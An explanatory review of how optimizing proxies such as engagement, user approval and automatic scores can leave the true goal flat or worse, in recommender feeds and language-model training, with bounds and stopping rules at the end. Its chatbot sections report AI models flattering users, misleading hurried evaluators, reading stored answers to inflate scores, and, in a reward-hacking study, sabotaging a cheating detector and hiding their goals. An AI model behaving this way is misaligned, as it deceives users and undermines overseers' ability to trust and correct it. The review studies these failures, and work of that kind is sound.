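Users engage with 19 items on an app with a strong pull and 20 on an app with better content, but their welfare is 1 on the first app and 20 on the second. Engagement is a good proxy for welfare when it rises because the content improves, but not when it rises because stopping gets harder. A platform that sees only total engagement can't tell which has happened. The same problem could affect any system that learns from people's reactions in the moment, including chatbots trained on user approval.

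The answer again depends on the baseline. Any increase in p is a reversal compared with the app that has no impulsive pull, but only the app with p = 0.95 leaves the user worse off than having no app, which gives a welfare of 0. A user who foresaw that loss would delete the app, and engagement would drop from 29 items to none. The risk of deletion limits how far a platform can raise p, but it does not protect people who misjudge how long they will stay or who open the app on impulse.

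### Do users prefer engagement ranking?

One way to distinguish what draws people's attention from what they value is to ask them what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between the two sets, in standard deviations.

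| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |

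Twitter had already found in internal tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Compared with chronological order, the natural baseline for a feed, the ranking slightly raised users' stated preference for the tweets they saw overall but lowered it for political tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences, which fits the results for political tweets much better than the rest.

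They also ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by the users' own ratings. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as under engagement ranking. Ranking by users' ratings may therefore help users without improving public debate much.

The audit captured a single moment, and ratings of individual tweets may not show how a feed affects users over a month. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in the summer of 2023, shortly after Twitter became X. They randomly assigned users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

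Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on their well-being, and the estimate is precise enough that a loss of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become noticeably happier either.

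A third experiment slightly favored engagement ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test other ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept each platform's usual ranking. The others got one of five alternatives designed to inform people or reduce hostility, for example by moving compassionate posts up or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being.

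The two alternatives that lowered this score most replaced some posts with content from accounts that people did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these alternatives may have removed posts that people valued. This is evidence that the usual rankings serve users better than some well-meant replacements, but the experiment did not include a chronological feed.

None of these three studies finds that engagement ranking leaves the average user worse off than a chronological feed. Heavy users or people who struggle to stop could still be worse off even if the average user isn't, as in the example of heavy and light users. These averages also provide little evidence about whether people would be better off without any feed.

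### Recommenders that change their users

A chronological feed contains posts from the accounts a user follows, and the ranking algorithm influences which accounts those are. Gauthier and colleagues measured this influence by switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. After the researchers switched it on, people began to follow more conservative political activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

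Experiments that turn a ranking algorithm off are therefore a poor test of how introducing it affected users. They compare the algorithm with a chronological feed that it has already helped to shape, not with the feed users had before. If such an experiment finds no difference, the algorithm may have had no effect, or its effects may have persisted after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their asymmetry could have another explanation, since the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the study did not measure.

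El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that changes its user's tastes, so the true reward of a given recommendation does not stay fixed. The user has an intrinsic preference of 0.2 on a scale of possible content. The user's current preference is a weighted average of this intrinsic preference and everything the algorithm has recommended so far:

current preference = (α · 0.2 + sum of past recommendations) / (α + number of past recommendations).

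The parameter α is the number of past recommendations that together count as much as the user's own taste, so a user with a low α is easily influenced. After each recommendation, the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts by an amount that depends on a step size. The designer picks the step size with the highest predicted satisfaction over 100 rounds, but the prediction assumes that α is 50 when it is actually 5.

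Across 100,000 random step sizes, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The step size with the highest predicted satisfaction had an actual score of 986, while the highest actual score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give no score for a starting policy, so choosing by prediction missed a large gain but may or may not have left users worse off than before. They also say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

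The reported satisfaction scores also cannot come from the formula exactly as printed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe satisfaction as closeness to the user's intrinsic preference, but their formula measures closeness to the user's current preference. By that formula, an algorithm that always recommends 0 would score about 367,000, far above the supposed best, because the user's taste drifts toward whatever the algorithm recommends. Measuring satisfaction against people's altered tastes will reward a recommender for altering them.

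### Effects on politics

Much of the concern about engagement ranking is about harm to society, but several large experiments have found no detectable effect on political polarization. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The chronological feeds reduced engagement and changed how much political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes over three months. They also showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking was better in that respect. Related experiments on Facebook that limited reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization either.

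Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm moved people's political views in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, on a combined measure of their policy priorities and opinions on current events. The algorithm showed more posts from activists and entertainers and fewer from news organizations, whose share of the feed fell from 27% to 11%. Whether a conservative shift is a harm depends on one's politics. Hostility between parties, which people on both sides might agree is bad, did not change significantly.

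Stray and colleagues did reduce that hostility, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party, each on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals roughly two and a half years of growth. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down the feed for ten days and narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. These results suggest that the platforms' usual rankings leave people slightly more hostile than some alternatives would. However, the experiments that compared the usual rankings with a chronological feed found no difference in hostility.

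In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalizing a ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarization and the reading of extreme content. Controlled experiments can isolate a mechanism, but the effect may be small or absent outside the experiment, where people see and read many other things.

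Reducing hostility does not necessarily reduce engagement. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Apparently, X could still benefit society without losing engagement. Simulations also leave some doubt about whether ranking by engagement increases engagement. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), switching to a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in a third of the simulated cases.

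### Facebook's 2018 change

*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes Facebook's early ranking as favoring clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. In January 2018 the company announced that it would give more weight to "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives, and said it expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. It was replacing a proxy it had come to distrust with one it thought was closer to users' well-being.

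In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about the effects of the new score, which gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry arguments produce many comments, and the company's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage and had unhealthy effects on political and news content. Some publishers and European political parties told Facebook they had shifted toward more negative or sensational posts because those now reached more people. Staff proposed fixes, and the company adopted some of them for political and health content.

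Facebook replied that any ranking system can be exploited, and that it had worked to reduce the harm once it understood the problem. It also said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. That last point is correct, so a simple comparison of public life before and after 2018 is unconvincing. The reported findings mostly concern which posts spread and how publishers responded, so they do not establish that users were worse off than under the old ranking.

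They do provide evidence of adversarial Goodhart, which the field experiments could not have detected. Publishers and politicians have a reason to write different posts when a platform changes the ranking for everyone, but not when researchers change it for a few thousand volunteers. Both groups in the experiment therefore continue to see posts written for the existing ranking. If that ranking has made posts angrier, the chronological comparison feed is angrier too, and the experiment will underestimate the harm. Assigning rankings to whole countries or language communities could capture this effect, but the field studies of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X all assigned them to individuals.

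## Does training on approval or test scores make language models worse?

Chatbot developers can measure approval by having people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick the better of two answers, or say which sales pitch would persuade them. For other tasks, developers use automatic scores, such as the number of tests a program passes or a second language model's judgment. All of these are proxies for answers that are true, useful or honest. Training on them has clearly made some models worse at the intended goal than they were before. In other well-known cases, performance on the goal did not change, or nobody measured it before training.

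### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, tried to limit the damage on April 27 by changing the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

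The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

A modest change in how two reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery over frankness. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.74. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.68. The ranking flips once the main signal's weight drops below 70%, even though both signals are as accurate as before.

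OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease and later said this was the wrong decision.

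The proxy was users' approval, the goal was a balanced and honest assistant, and the starting point was the previous version of GPT-4o. OpenAI restored that version, which shows that it judged the update worse for this goal. OpenAI published no sycophancy score for either version, so the size of the loss is unknown. The update may have worsened only how the model treated its users, since the evaluations that looked good covered math and coding as well as chat.

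OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief A/B test of a chatbot has the same weakness as a brief test of search ads, because it ends before people have learned how much to trust what they see.

### Wrong answers that look right

Approval can also rise because mistakes become harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two 7-billion-parameter models, which are far weaker than today's. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The starting points were versions of these models that had learned to imitate example answers.

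The researchers then trained the models on scores meant to stand in for human approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers to the same kind of question and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programs, the score was whether the code passed the two simplest tests. People then judged the models' answers to 250 problems per task, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The true reward was correctness, which the researchers measured using careful readers without a time limit for the questions and a much larger set of tests for the programs.

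| Training score | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted | People's overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so it plateaued. If the goal is for people to be able to tell when the model is wrong, the result is a reversal. With the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A user who acts only on answers they judge correct would also act on more wrong answers than before training, although the model makes no more mistakes.

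The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on simple tests of their own, much like those used for the training score. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's. Yet the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests, while the error in the starting model's program was easy to find.

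More feedback from the same people would probably not have helped. The training score for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another, which was only 0.63. The score already imitated a hurried human judge well, but it lacked information that such judges don't have, and estimating their judgments more accurately would not supply it.

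### Flattering advice

Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted to find the right answer and earned more when they did. People who ask for personal advice may also want to hear that they have done nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

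They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who received affirmation were 25% to 62% more convinced they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. Both effects were smallest in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about half of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Participants still rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the same source again.

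Here the proxy is the quality rating, and the goal is advice that helps people handle a conflict well. But the experiments have no baseline, because nobody measured how willing people were to apologize before the chat, or how willing they would have been without it. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the comparison model in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from that model's disapproval making people more apologetic than they had been. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some of these people may have had little to apologize for.

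Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say people often took neutral replies as approval. They suggest that flattery may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. That would be a reversal, but their design can't confirm it.

The experiments also involved no training, since the researchers just told the chatbot how to behave. The results are still evidence about the proxy's errors, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. If repair is usually the better outcome, training on those ratings alone would favor worse advice from the first step, and the true reward might never rise, even initially.

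### Messages tuned to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, on an audience's choices. The models, with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. The audience was another language model playing 20 people with different personalities. It compared pairs of messages, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the ones it preferred. In the version shown in the table, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked new messages for false claims against the original product description, biography or article.

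| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

If the goal is honest persuasion and the starting point is the untrained model, five of the six rows are reversals. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts after training. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

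Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a change from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's social media posts. It is also unclear whether the audience's taste caused all of the increases. When Qwen learned only from the winning sales pitches, without the comments, its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but its rate of false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches in a thousand. Since the audience hardly preferred the new pitches, it is doubtful that its taste explains the added errors. Further training on a model's own writing may make it less accurate regardless of what the audience likes.

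Llama's social media posts are a counterexample, because they became both more popular and more accurate. Their rate of false claims fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while the other model's rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern. But if the same training tends to bring different models to about the same rate, whether it makes a model less accurate will depend on how accurate the model was at the start.

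### Legal answers without a verdict

Automatic scores can produce much larger losses. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, to write answers that looked lawyerly. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The goal was to answer yes-or-no legal questions correctly. Sahoo and Shenk tested the model before and after this training on 320 questions not used in training.

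| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions that received a yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |

This is a clear reversal, and accuracy was already falling early in training. On a separate set of 84 questions, it fell from 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45.

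The first view explains this result well. The shared resource was space, because the model could write at most 256 tokens per answer. The proxy rewarded extra words up to about 308, more than would fit, and the instructions told the model to put its yes or no at the end. By the second half of training, its answers averaged 250 tokens, and legal padding had left no room for the yes or no.

Sahoo and Shenk call the result abstention and say they have proved that never committing to an answer is the best response to such a proxy. Their proof assumes that the model can write equally long, jargon-filled text with or without a verdict. In that case the proxy scores both equally, and the proof finds a strict advantage for abstaining only when answers with a verdict are shorter. In this experiment, the length limit could have created that advantage. The model may have learned to avoid committing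 itself, or it may have run out of room. Sahoo and Shenk point out that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

The size of the reversal also depends on how unanswered questions are scored. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a second score during training that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, the untrained model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, for an average of 0.10, while the trained model averaged about 0.035. The loss is small by this measure because the untrained model scored only slightly above the 0 it would have received for answering nothing. A client who needed an answer would care more about the drop in correct answers from 50% to 7%, while one who might act on a wrong answer would care more about the second score.

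The model may still have been able to reason about law, since it was right more often when it answered. But it answered only about 35 of the questions. On the set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

A similar collapse can happen when the score comes from a model that is supposed to check correctness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on reasoning problems in which a second language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer. The responses shrank to short openings, such as a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge marked them correct. If the model could solve any of the problems before training, it became worse at the intended task, because the shortened responses contained no solutions.

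### A judge's favorite words

In the production system whose approval rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, by contrast, the proxy improved without any loss to the goal. The system, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), reviewed contracts and gave a reason for each problem it found. A judge model checked whether the reason agreed with a human reviewer's, and an optimizer repeatedly rewrote the system's prompt to raise the judge's score. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer added an instruction to begin every reason with a fixed preamble full of them.

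Precision did not change, so this is a plateau. The people who used the reviews had more boilerplate to read but were otherwise no worse off. The percentages also rest on few cases, since none of the test sets that Wahi lists as scoring reasons has more than 19.

Wahi reports that some agents found stored answers from earlier evaluations and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. The first score overstated the agents' ability to read contracts, but that ability had not declined, so this was not a reversal either.

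Optimization did do harm in another of Wahi's cases. A bug in the software that loaded the human reviewers' decisions marked some defective contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly pointed out the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The new prompt scored higher than the old one but was worse at the job. Wahi calls this reversal a capability regression but gives no figure for its size.

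The keyword case and the tax case used the same method on the same kind of work, but their proxies had different errors. In the keyword case, the judge rewarded certain words, which the system could add without harming the intended goal or changing anything else it did. In the tax case, the faulty label penalized correct work, so the system could raise its score only by doing less of that work.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

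In the examples so far, models got worse at the task they were trained on. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published in November 2025, gives evidence that the damage can spread beyond that task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. The proxy was passing the tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problems.

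At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to work on the research project's own code, which included a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to have better goals than it did. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. This is a reversal if the goal is good conduct in general and the starting point is the same model before it began to cheat.

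When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehavior at the end of training was 75% to 90% lower than without that instruction. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from its training data to associate forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with other kinds of bad conduct.

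None of the three views directly predicts this kind of reversal, which arises because training a neural network on one task changes what it does on others. Answering honestly about its goals does not compete with passing coding tests for any scarce resource, and the coding proxy did not score those answers, so it could not have scored them too high or too low. The result on independent errors assumes that training on one task does not affect behavior on others.

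The results show that a developer who measures only the trained task can miss most of a reversal. The rates do not measure how often reversals happen in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

### When hard optimization helps

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward instead of an imitation of human approval. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose in both tasks, and people's tendency to accept wrong answers increased much less than before. Because the same kind of training improved the same models when the reward was accurate, the imitation of human approval most likely caused the earlier plateau in correctness.

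DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided a much larger example in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems in subjects such as math and programming, with most of the reward coming from automatic checks of the final answer. Over thousands of training steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American math competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had not trained on the competition problems, so the gain did not come only from memorizing answers. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model, partly because it expected the model to exploit one over so much training.

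A gain on new problems is weaker evidence of general improvement when the same judge also grades the problems used for tuning. In Wahi's largest test set, an optimized prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 cases held back from the optimizer. Wahi considers this the one result in the study that supports a claim of general improvement. But the gain on the held-back cases was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the result by one. The same language model graded both groups, so a preamble that led it to grade more leniently would have raised both scores.

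Even R1-Zero's success was limited to what the reward covered. Its written reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. The check on the final answer didn't measure either problem, and DeepSeek added other kinds of training to make the reasoning of its next model, R1, easier to read.

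## Can a reversal be predicted or stopped in time?

Researchers found the reversals in earlier sections by measuring the true reward after optimizing the proxy, but a developer needs to know before a reversal happens. The two points to predict are the peak, after which more optimization lowers the true reward, and the crossing, where the true reward falls back to its starting value. They can be far apart. In the toy example that peaked at 12 samples, the crossing came at 156, so a developer who stopped in between would have lost part of the gain without causing a reversal.

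### What correlation can and cannot settle

Carefully scoring a sample of the reference policy's outputs shows how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward, but this correlation doesn't reliably predict a reversal. In Gans's three-answer example, the correlation is 0.88, and strong optimization still causes a reversal. If the proxy instead gave the same answers scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.30, it would exaggerate how bad the rare answer is, and the correlation would drop to 0.52. But no amount of optimization would do harm, because the proxy would still rank the answers correctly.

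Correlation alone can't locate the peak or the crossing. It averages over all of the reference policy's outputs, but both points depend on the highest-scoring ones, which may be rare.

A developer can check for an immediate decline before optimizing anything. In best-of-n, going from one sample to two changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between an output's true reward and its proxy percentile (as a fraction from 0 to 1). If that covariance is negative, adding the second sample lowers the average true reward. Telling a correlation of 0.1 from zero takes about 400 outputs scored on both the proxy and the true reward.

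### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the correlation with a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This excludes the negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse if optimized, but which nobody would choose as a proxy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy, so it is the same as a reversal.

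Their main theorem covers any policy π that never does anything the reference policy π₀ would never do:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }.

Under the reference policy, r is the correlation between the true and proxy rewards, and σ and σ̂ are their respective standard deviations. χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which compares how the two policies spend their time. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, the new policy's share of time there divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's share of time, minus one. If the new policy always did something the reference policy did one time in fifty, χ² would be 49.

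The square root is the largest proxy gain that could have come from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. Any gain beyond that must reflect a real improvement.

In the three-answer example, σ is 0.156 and σ̂ is 0.070. At λ = 0.05, the average proxy reward has risen by 0.88 standard deviations and χ² is 0.78. The square root term is 0.42, and subtracting it from 0.88 leaves 0.46. Dividing by r gives 0.52 standard deviations of true reward, or 0.081. The true reward must therefore be at least 0.824, and its actual value is 0.857.

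| λ | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | χ² | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.824 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 2.9 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 1.16 | 23 | 0.542 | 0.555 |

The guaranteed value and the actual value both fall below the starting point at a λ of about 0.0083. They match only because there are three answers. With more answers, the guaranteed value usually falls below the starting point before the actual value does, so a developer who relied on the guarantee would stop too soon. A guaranteed value below the starting point doesn't mean a reversal will occur, since the true reward may be much higher.

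The guarantee is also harder to obtain with a weak proxy. The proxy gain, in standard deviations, can never exceed √χ². The guarantee rules out a reversal only if the gain reaches 87% of that maximum when the correlation r is 0.5, but only 14% when r is 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any imperfect correlation, there are environments where a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

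Measuring r is a bigger practical problem. The bad answer in the example appears one time in fifty, so a sample of 50 outputs misses it 36% of the time. Without it, the other two answers have a correlation of exactly 1, which makes the square root zero. A developer who saw only those two would conclude that any amount of optimization was safe.

### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound to derive a training objective, Ĵ(π) − λ√χ², which they maximize. The theoretically recommended value of λ is σ̂√(1 − r²), so the penalty should be stronger when the proxy is less accurate. Their penalty differs from the usual KL penalty, which compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation.

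The first difference is that χ² here also depends on which situations a policy reaches. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. Raising the chance to 2% hardly changes its actions, but in one of the paper's constructions it cuts the good state's share of the time spent in the two states from a half to about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in actions alone cannot guarantee that a reversal won't happen, however a developer scales it. For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt and receives one score, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

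The second difference is how heavily each penalty weighs outputs that were rare under the reference policy. If the new policy makes a reply 1,000 times as likely, that reply counts as about 7 in the average that defines the KL divergence and as 999 in the average that defines χ². Zhang and colleagues' Rényi penalty works similarly, because the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²).

Without a penalty, all five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested ended in reversals. The table gives the median true reward with each penalty, where higher is better.

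| Task | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The KL penalty prevented large losses in all five tasks, but in the pandemic and diabetes tasks the agent performed about as well as it had at the start. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every task, though its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between runs. Avoiding a reversal didn't always bring a large improvement. In the diabetes task, the χ² penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11%.

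These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't do that, although the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. Some runs can also be much worse than the median. Another variant, a KL penalty on situations alone, had a median of −1,340 in traffic, but its standard deviation over five runs was 22,600, so at least one run must have ended far below the base policy.

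### Finding the peak from a scored sample

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, searches directly for the level of optimization where the average true reward peaks. It needs a calibration sample of the reference policy's outputs with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to use on every output. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile, estimates how the average true reward would change with slightly more optimization, and searches for the setting where this change is zero.

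In best-of-n, an extra sample makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely to be selected and all the others less likely. The cutoff is the percentile e^(−1/n), which is the 94th percentile with 16 samples and the 99th with 100. When true reward peaks, the gain from outputs above the cutoff exactly offsets the loss from outputs below it.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on their Reddit summaries, using the proxy that reversed the order of the top 5%. They compared plain best-of-n with a softer version, which picks one of the n outputs at random but favors those with higher scores. With the best setting, the softer version did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. That is an improvement over best-of-n that had already over-optimized the proxy, not over a single draw, and this proxy could not have caused a reversal. For their small trained proxies, they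 found the best settings by searching over the measured results.

The same calibration sample could also locate the crossing, which HedgeTune does not estimate. A developer can use the scores to estimate the average true reward for any n and find where it falls back to its value for a single draw. But the crossing is harder to estimate than the peak because it depends on fewer outputs. In best-of-n, nearly two-thirds of the winners come from the top 1/n of the proxy's ranking. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, that is about 83 at the toy example's peak (n = 12) but only six at its crossing (n = 156). Using 83 top-ranked outputs at the crossing too would take 13 times as many scores.

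Plotting the whole curve also helps avoid mistaking another point for the peak. The slope is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak, and a curve can turn more than once, so a search that stops at the first point of zero slope may find the wrong one.

Calibration suits best-of-n because best-of-n only selects outputs sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can reach outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, and a sample from that policy contains little information about them.

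### Stopping before the true reward could fall

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores during training. The rule represents each policy as a point in a flat-sided shape and each reward as a direction. The developer must supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

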